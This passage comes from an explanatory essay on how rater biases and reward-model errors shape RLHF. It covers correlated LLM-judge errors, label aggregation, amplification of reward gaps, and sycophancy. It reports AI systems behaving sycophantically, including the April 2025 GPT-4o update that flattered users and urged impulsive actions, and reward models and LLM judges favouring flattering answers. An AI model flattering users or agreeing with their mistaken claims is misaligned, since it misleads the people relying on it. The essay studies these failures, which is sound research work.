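More raters make the average more precise, but it converges on 55%. A reward model trained on all the labels learns a gap of 0.2 in favor of the wrong answer, however many labels there are. Majority voting turns the same lean into near-unanimity. The last column gives the log-odds of the majority's choice, which is the gap a reward model would learn if trained only on the majority's choices for many pairs like this one. With 101 raters per pair, that gap is more than eight times the 0.2 learned from the individual labels.

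Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found this effect when they asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to price 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and reasonably leaned toward a low price when unsure, and a vote count includes that same knowledge once for every voter.

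In practice, the size of this effect depends on how many people judge the same pair. An arena visitor is usually the only person to vote on a given pair of answers, and Nvidia's dataset used only three to five raters per pair. With so few raters, a majority vote adds little to their shared bias, so the bias in such datasets is mostly what the raters started with.

### How independent are LLM judges?

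Developers who use LLM judges often combine several, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common label.

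The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, which allowed for some items being harder than others, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if they had been independent.

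Using different companies' models helped little, since the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

This result depends partly on treating the human majority as correct. If nine models agree with one another but disagree with most people on an ambiguous item, the models may not be wrong. But Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers whose correct labels did not come from that human vote. There, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones, and their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

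*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that errors were more independent among weaker models than among stronger ones. Its main panel had ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two different prompts each. On 1,133 preference pairs, their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, making the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The cause of this higher correlation is unclear, since adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the weaker models hardly changed it on this dataset.

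A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. On the 400 pairs that all the panels judged, the three strong models' majority was right 93.3% of the time, while the majority of a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models, equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, was right 91.5% of the time. But a low effective number does reduce how much confidence the votes justify. Ten judges who each vote on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, and an analyst who treats them as 1,000 separate observations will be overconfident. On one category of prompts, Hossain and colleagues found that this mistake produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of samples where a test that counted each pair once found none. On math prompts, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

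### What is known about human raters

Human raters' errors seem to be less correlated than those of LLM judges, but the evidence is weaker. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the sentence tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pooled answers to each item rather than following ten particular people, so the estimate misses any tendency of certain raters to err together. It also treats the human majority as correct, so a bias that most people share on an item doesn't count as an error.

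The listening experiment shows how a reliable average can depend on something other than quality. Broukhim and colleagues had one group read the answers and another listen to the same words, and each group's average scores were fairly reliable. Yet the two groups preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Many of these answers were close in score, and the groups agreed more often when both had a clear favorite. Still, reading or listening evidently shifted the scores of whole groups of raters. Both groups also scored longer answers higher, readers more so. Averaging nine raters' scores removed most of the individual noise but not this preference for length, which may or may not have tracked quality.

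### Agreement can reflect insight or bias

The reliability figure of 0.24 for a single reader is a kind of correlation between raters. Broukhim and colleagues treat a high figure as a good sign, because raters who respond to the answers themselves should agree. Kohli treats correlation as a problem, because it is between errors. Telling these two kinds of correlation apart requires knowing which labels are errors, and preference labels don't include that information.

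Let $q$ be the quality gap on a pair, $b$ the shared bias and $e_i$ the individual error of rater $i$, so that the rater perceives a gap of $q + b + e_i$. Over many pairs, the covariance between two raters' perceived gaps is

$$\mathrm{Var}(q+b) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,b),$$

because the individual errors are independent of everything else. Swapping $q$ and $b$ leaves this unchanged. A crowd that responds strongly to quality and weakly to polish can therefore produce the same pattern of agreement as a crowd that does the reverse, no matter how many raters there are.

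*VoirDire* (2026) proves a similar result for panels of LLM judges. The judges' outputs may show that they respond to something in common, but not whether it is quality or a nuisance such as length or fluency. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *CARE*. Their method models judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared confounders, and separates the two without any correct answers to learn from. In tests on 12 benchmarks, it cut error by up to 26.8%. The two results are compatible if the method's assumptions about how quality and confounders affect scores are right. But the method then relies on those assumptions to tell quality from confounders, because the scores alone can't, and a developer would need some outside evidence to check those assumptions.

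### Giving reliable raters more weight

Defenders of pooling can reply that a simple average or majority vote is a crude method. Some raters are careful and some are not, and a better method would give the careful ones more weight. The classic version is due to Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It treats the correct labels and each rater's error rates as unknown and estimates them together:

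1. Guess the correct label for every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing that rater's labels with the guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to the raters who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guesses stop changing.

In the simplest case, a rater with estimated accuracy $a$ gets a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who guesses at random gets zero. The method doesn't require an answer key, and it works well when most raters are better than chance and their errors are independent given the correct label.

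In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested a method that infers each rater's reliability from how that rater's choices vary with everyone else's. They used simulated raters, who compared clips of simulated walking robots. In crowds of 7, 11 and 15, the method usually beat majority voting, most clearly when some raters were much more error-prone than others. The simulated raters made independent errors, and the method assumes that most raters share the right idea of what the robot should do.

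When most raters share a bias, reweighting can make the pooled labels worse. Suppose nine raters judge 100 pairs, and in 40 of these the wrong answer is the more polished one. Six raters pick the more polished answer 95% of the time. The other three look up the facts and are always right.

The six outvote the three, so the first guess at the correct label is nearly always the polished answer. Measured against those guesses, each of the six appears to be right about 95% of the time and gets a weight of about 2.9. The three who checked appear to be right only about 60% of the time, mostly on pairs where the polished answer was also correct, and each gets a weight of about 0.4. In the next round, a rater who fell for the polish therefore counts about seven times as much as one who looked up the facts. Further rounds reinforce the mistake, because the method has correctly identified that most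 of the raters respond to the same thing, but treats their preference for polish as accuracy.

Kohli's panel gives a milder example with real data. On the main sentence task, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Across four datasets, the method closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the majority and independent voting. Weighting judges by their accuracy on known answers did no better, and developers normally lack that information.

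Researchers have extended the method to allow for hard items and different kinds of expertise. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that these extensions typically still assume votes are independent given the correct label and the other hidden variables, and it models the dependence between judges directly. Knowing that six votes are largely copies of one another stops them from counting as six separate pieces of evidence, but it does not establish that what they share is a mistake.

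### Choosing the answer that is more popular than people expect

Prelec and colleagues ask people which answer they think is right and what share of other people they expect to choose each answer. They then select the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

Prelec and colleagues' main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Asking people how confident they were did not help, because those who said yes and those who said no were about equally sure. The researchers also prove that votes and confidence cannot settle such a question in general, since two questions with opposite answers can produce exactly the same votes and confidence.

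Predictions can settle it. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two figures, and everyone starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. Each person then learns something that inclines them toward yes or no, and updates by Bayes' rule:

- Someone inclined to yes thinks there is a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital. That person expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes.
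- Someone inclined to no thinks there is a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% chance. That person expects 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% to say yes.

Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, but 60% of people say it is and 40% say it is not. Yes voters predict that 78% of people will vote yes, and no voters predict 66%, so the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. Yes gets 13 points less than predicted and no gets 13 points more, so the rule selects no, although most people voted yes.

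The same result holds for other numbers. In the model, an answer always gets more votes when it is correct than when it is not. People who are unsure predict a vote between those two levels, so on average they underestimate the vote for the correct answer.

The rule could still pick the correct answer to the treaty question. Suppose 55% of raters choose the polished answer, but the raters on average expect 70% to choose it, because those who looked up the year realize that most people won't. The plain answer then wins because it gets 45% of the votes, more than the expected 30%. This works only if enough raters know the year and foresee that others will be fooled.

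Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On state capitals it made 48% fewer. For art prices it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias toward low prices. The groups were small, with 20 to 51 people in most studies. The improvement was just 14% on the general-knowledge questions, the only ones answered by workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On most of those questions the average prediction was close to an even split, which gave the rule little useful information. Paid raters who hurry through their predictions might cause the same problem.

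The rule has done less well with language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested it on LLM agents, using predictions calculated from the statistical relation between their answers, and found it no better than a majority vote. The paper's explanation is that models are more capable than people and have weaker systematic biases for the rule to exploit. That is hard to reconcile with Kohli's panel, in which all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

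Many preference labels concern questions that have no correct answer, such as which of two poems is better. Prelec and colleagues say their rule can be used for questions whose answers nobody can verify, including disputes about artistic merit, but their proof assumes that one answer is correct and that people have evidence about it. In the art study they also asked people whether they liked each work and how many others would like it, but the published analysis covers only the questions about price, which have right answers.

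The rule can fail on matters of pure taste. Suppose 55% of readers prefer an answer with bullet points, but readers on average expect 70% to prefer it. The rule would select the version without bullet points. If the two versions are equally accurate and the aim is to please readers, this overrides the majority only because people misjudged one another's tastes. Condorcet's theorem has the same limit, because it assumes that one answer is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may express desires, with no fact that could make them correct.

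In peer review, no answer key exists for the quality of a paper, but most reviewers would agree that a famous author or a long proof should not raise its score. Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, ask reviewers to predict one another's scores and use the predictions to correct for such signals. They prove that the chance of ranking papers wrongly approaches zero as the number of reviewers grows, if reviewers adjust their predictions to the noise and bias in the scores. A reviewer who is impressed by a long proof but doesn't realize that others will be too would not meet that condition.

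## The view that training amplifies what raters share

On the treaty question, 45% of raters choose the correct answer, so the polished wrong answer gets a reward about 0.2 higher, however many labels a developer pools. Training pushes the policy toward whichever answer scores higher instead of matching the raters' split, so this small lead in reward can become a large lead in how often the chatbot gives the wrong answer.

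Shapira and colleagues work out when training amplifies a bias that raters share. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but their results on optimization apply to any measurable feature of an answer, including polish.

### How a small reward gap grows

The ideal trained policy weights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$. If the starting model gives the two treaty answers equally often, the trained policy gives the wrong one with odds of $e^{0.2\beta}$ to 1. The table shows how often it does so as optimization pressure rises.

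| Optimization pressure (β) | Even start | Wrong answer starts at 1% | Even start, no bonus for polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% | 2% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% | 0.03% |

At β = 1 and an even start, the policy gives the wrong answer exactly as often as raters choose it. At β = 10 (a weight of 0.1 on the distance penalty), a 55–45 split among raters becomes 88–12. Without the polish bonus (last column), the correct answer leads by 0.4, and training at β = 10 nearly eliminates the wrong answer. Training amplifies quality just as it amplifies bias, so the outcome on a given pair depends on which is larger.

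Real prompts have more than two possible answers, so Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ has some feature and 0 if it does not. The change in how often the policy produces the feature is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right].$$

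The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers with the feature tend to have a higher exponentiated reward. For the treaty question at β = 10, the two exponentiated rewards are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and 1, so $Z$ is 4.19 and the covariance is 1.60. The shift is therefore 1.60/4.19, or 38 percentage points.

For a yes-or-no feature, the shift can also be written as

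$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers with and without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from amplification. The third column of the table suggests that this protection has limits, because a wrong answer that starts at 1% still reaches 36% at β = 20.

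At low pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is roughly $1 + \beta r$, and the direction of the shift depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of answers without it. At high pressure, the averages no longer settle the direction, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose every polished wrong answer scores 1, while 99% of the plain correct answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. The wrong answers have a much higher average reward, and training makes them more common when β is below about 2.2. Above that, the few correct answers that score 3 outweigh them, and the wrong answers become less common than they were at the start.

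Best-of-N works in a similar way, except that only the ranking of rewards matters. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. The shift is then

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right).$$

If the two treaty answers were the only ones possible, the correct answer would be selected only when all N draws were correct. With four draws from an even start, the wrong answer would be selected 94% of the time, whether its lead in reward was 0.2 or 0.002. In practice, answers differ in many other ways that affect their rewards, so a small gap has less effect. If the rewards for correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.2 between the means raises the wrong answers' share from 50% to only about 60% with 32 draws.

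### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward to the raters through their measure of rater bias, the average log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the feature. They average over the mixed pairs that the starting model would produce, in which only one answer has the feature. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, and the reward model has unlimited labels and enough flexibility, this average equals the mean reward gap.

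Answers with the feature can win most comparisons without having a positive mean reward gap, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose the starting model produces ten polished wrong answers equally often. Nine of them give a plausible but wrong year, and each beats a plain correct answer 60% of the time. The tenth gives a future year and wins only 1% of the time. Overall, the polished wrong answers win 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09, and the mean reward gap favors the correct answers.

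This offers less protection than it may seem to, because training can teach the model to stop producing the tenth answer and shift toward the other nine. In this example, the wrong answers become less common only when β is below about 0.1. At β = 10, starting from an even split, they make up about 98% of the output.

The link between raters and rewards also weakens if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices poorly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference, on mixed pairs, between the raters' choice probabilities and those the fitted reward implies. If all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the mean reward gap can fall short of the raters' average log-odds by at most $\varepsilon/[\delta(1-\delta)]$. With probabilities between 10% and 90%, average log-odds of 0.2 guarantee a positive gap only if the average error is under 1.8 percentage points. This is a worst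 case, but Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which raters' log-odds average 0.32 in favor of agreement and the fitted reward still slightly disfavors it.

The same theory yields a penalty that would cancel the amplification. It also leads to the conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when people label answers to their own prompts.

### Tests on open models

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with three open reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

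On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better at favoring corrections.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether this tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They applied best-of-N to a different language model and tracked how often the selected answer was sycophantic. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favored agreement and fell on prompts where it had favored correction, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

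However, the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in length, warmth or assertiveness. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style may explain part of the measured gap. They also measured the tilt in reward models, not in labels, so the experiment is better evidence that optimization amplifies the tilt than that raters are its source.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how a known bias changed during training. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that tended to make an LLM judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they wrote one scoring rubric that emphasized it and one that emphasized its opposite, and trained a small Llama model on each. They compared how often the two models agreed with users who should have been corrected.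 The difference grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

By the end, all 20 pairs differed in the same direction, but the effect was modest, with inappropriate agreement averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that bias in the reward accumulated in the policy, but not that the policy ended up more biased than the judge, which is what amplification means in the treaty example.

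Amplification is reported more clearly for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly increased a slight preference in the labels for longer answers.

### How strong is the lean in human labels?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user in three datasets of human preference labels. In HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic collected from paid workers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena's votes and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

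They call this signal weak, and in most pairs from the last two datasets the answers were equally agreeable. But excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is a log-odds of about 0.36, more than the 0.2 in the treaty example. If amplification works as the theory describes, a lean that looks weak in the labels can still matter a great deal.

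A better objection is that agreeing with the user is often right. Much of the lean toward agreement came from prompts where the user had made a valid claim. On invalid moral claims, where agreement is a fault, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether raters share a bias toward agreement seems to depend on who they are, what they are asked to do and what the prompt is about.

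*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the amplification view. It measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, the models were already, on average, about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

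The theory can explain some of this. One model already agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference training, which makes $p(1-p)$ small and leaves little room for a further shift. The same explanation does not fit the results on factual questions, where the models gave up correct answers under pressure about half the time. On those questions, preference training reduced sycophancy in two of the three families. The theory predicts such a fall when the reward favors correction on balance, as it did on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts. Still, these results mean that preference training does not reliably make sycophancy worse, and that much of the problem exists before any reward is involved.

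Yang and colleagues still found some evidence that the preference signal is biased. They located a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user. In all three model families, the chosen answers in the preference data scored higher along this direction than the rejected ones. The researchers also point out that larger models wrote many of the example answers used in fine-tuning. Those larger models had already been through preference training, so they may have passed on raters' biases indirectly.

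### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of a GPT‑4o update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

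On this account, nobody's preferences had to change for the model to become more sycophantic. Suppose the primary signal scores correction above agreement by 0.3, and user ratings score agreement above correction by 0.5. A reward made up of 80% primary signal and 20% ratings favors correction by 0.14, while an even mix favors agreement by 0.10. Optimization then pushes the policy the other way. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.)

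OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. If users share a preference for answers that agree with them, asking a larger number of users whether they like the answers will not reveal sycophancy.

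The case fits the amplification view but doesn't test it. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and has not reported each change's separate effect. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer rather than comparing two.

### Biases that the reward model adds

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences and not from a failure of reward modeling. Their derivation assumes a reward model with unlimited labels and flexibility. Such a model learns the raters' preferences exactly, so sycophancy could hardly come from anything else. Real reward models learn from limited data and have to generalize, so they may pick up biases that the raters don't have.

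Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. A rewrite can introduce other changes by accident, so they had the model rewrite the result again to undo the strengthening, then paired the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 such counterfactual pairs per feature, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

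Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. The features differed a great deal:

- **Structure.** The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.
- **Jargon and vagueness.** The reward models favored the altered answers far more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs.
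- **Length.** The reward models scored the wordier version higher in 60.1% of pairs, and often disagreed with people about which pairs those should be.
- **Sycophancy.** The reward models favored flattering answers slightly less often than people did, although they too disagreed with people on about 40% of individual pairs.

Some disagreement between reward models and people arises just from turning scores into choices. A reward model that had learned the treaty question's gap of 0.2 perfectly would score the wrong answer higher every time, although only 55% of raters choose it. But a reward model that only exaggerated people's preferences in this way would still score the majority's choice higher in most pairs, and on jargon and vagueness the reward models scored it lower in most pairs. Ties may account for part of this. People could call a pair even, and the published formula counts any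 pair without a majority for the altered answer as a preference for the original.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, the features correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. The reward models seem to have turned slight patterns in the labels into strong preferences.

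Those labels could favor jargon even if the raters didn't like it. If experts write better answers and also use more technical terms, raters who care only about quality will choose answers with jargon more often. A reward model can then learn to reward the technical terms, which are easier to detect than expertise. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon without adding expertise, the reward models still favored the jargon, while people mostly did not.

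To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. They kept the chosen answer as the preferred one, so the new pairs taught the reward model that the feature does not make an answer better. After further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

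Nearly all of the improvement was on vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points on length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. The reward models had not valued structure or sycophancy more than people did, so training against those features overcorrected. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train chatbots on the corrected reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behavior is unknown.

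Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges may therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that the human labels did not have. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports sycophancy, overconfidence and a sensitivity to the style of particular language models even in state-of-the-art reward models.

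### Values inherited from pretraining

The language model inside a reward model learns from a vast amount of text before it is trained on any preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues asked whether some of that learning carries over into the rewards in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer.

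Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before developers trained them to follow instructions.

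To rule out differences in the labels, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early on, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In their experiments, largely removing the gap took around 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both of the others with that much data. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

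If reward models trained on identical labels give different rewards, at least one of them has values that did not come from the raters, though the experiment cannot show which one. The experiment also used mostly one-word answers to questions about values, so it is not direct evidence about polish or confidence. But the same mechanism may well apply to them, since a base model has also learned what authoritative writing looks like.

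### Which part of the problem each account explains

The two accounts concern different steps. Adding the reward model's own errors to the earlier sum gives

$$\text{learned reward gap} = \text{quality gap} + \text{shared bias} + \text{reward-model error}.$$

The theorems about optimization take the reward gap between two responses as given. At β = 10, a gap of 0.2 raises the higher-scoring response's probability from 50% to 88%, whether the gap came from the raters' preference for headings or the reward model's bias toward jargon. The rival account is consistent with this amplification but differs on where the gap comes from.

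The evidence suggests that the preference for lists comes from the raters, because people and reward models favored lists to a similar degree. It also suggests that the preference for jargon and vagueness comes from the reward model, and that the difference between "freedom" and "love" comes from the base model. Sycophancy has several sources. Some human labels favor unwarranted agreement, LLM judges favor it more strongly, and in the models Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began.

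What a developer can do about a bias depends on its source. More careful raters would reduce the shared bias, but a reward model could still score jargon as if it were expertise. More varied training pairs could correct that error, but the model would still learn any preference the raters really share. Optimizing less strongly limits the damage from both, but it also gives up some of the benefit of good labels. Even with no bias, a policy trained at β = 1 would give the wrong year 40% of the time.

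## The view that presentation is part of what people want

Some of what makes an answer look good also makes it easier to use, though the polish on the wrong treaty answer has so far counted only as a bias worth 0.6 in log-odds. Someone comparing three phone plans can do it faster from a table than from a paragraph with the same prices. A long answer may be long because it covers a case the user forgot to mention. An example about a well-known company is easier to follow than one about an obscure company.

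Suppose a third of the 0.6 bonus for layout reflects real help to the reader. Then 0.2 belongs in the quality gap, and a developer who removes the whole bonus removes too much. The labels don't show how to divide the bonus, so the developer has to decide how much users ought to care about layout, and that judgment replaces the users' own. Replacing it is hardest to defend when the raters have some authority over how the system should behave, which is one of the roles Coyne describes. Arena's style adjustment removes layout from a ranking in this way, though whether the adjusted ranking measures capability better is a separate question.

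People seem to vote mostly for reasons a designer would respect. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest why each voter preferred the winning answer in 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena. After they grouped similar reasons, 21 categories covered more than 89% of the reasons. A vote could have several reasons. Clarity applied to 48% of votes, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29% and conciseness to 15%. Clarity and thoroughness are partly matters of presentation. The mix varied by topic, with humor almost absent from computing questions but more common in the arts and humanities.

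A language model inferred these reasons from the answers; the voters did not give them. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed a sample of votes to 50 other people, who picked the model's suggested reason more than 70% of the time, but these people were also guessing from the two answers. If the winning answer is long, the model may attribute the vote to a preference for thoroughness when the voter was only impressed by the length.

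### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of model answers. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 with 1,396 participants born in 75 countries. Before talking to any model, participants rated how much seven qualities mattered to them, from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89. Up to four models then answered the same prompt, and participants scored each answer from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 scores.

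Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest link with the scores. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher, holding fixed the other measured features, the model and the answer's position on the screen. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with a score 3.7 points higher, and the same increase in the use of lists and headings with a score 1.9 points higher.

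People may still be reporting what they want accurately. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so they may have treated length as a sign of qualities they value. Length may even have been a fair sign, because the models were instructed to keep their answers under 50 words, which left little room for padding. But Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of accuracy, so they could not test whether the longer answers were more factual.

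How closely people's scores matched their stated priorities depended on how the researchers measured each quality. People who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But they did not, on average, give more weight to the textual feature meant to represent it, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. Direct requests were more informative about length, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later.

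Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, recontacted 530 participants two years after the original study. Of these, 92% agreed that their old description of how an AI should behave still fit. In blind conversations, participants preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to the original model. The trained models wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favorite by about 1.6.

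With length held fixed, specific content predicted ratings best. Each extra point for specificity, which a language model scored on a ten-point scale, went with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100. That supports the view that people reward substance. But each extra point for sycophancy also went with a rating 2.3 points higher, and each extra point for acting like a friend went with a rating 1.1 points higher. Anyone who defends users' preference for lists simply because users have it must either accept their preference for flattery too or explain why it is different.

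### One ranking for many people

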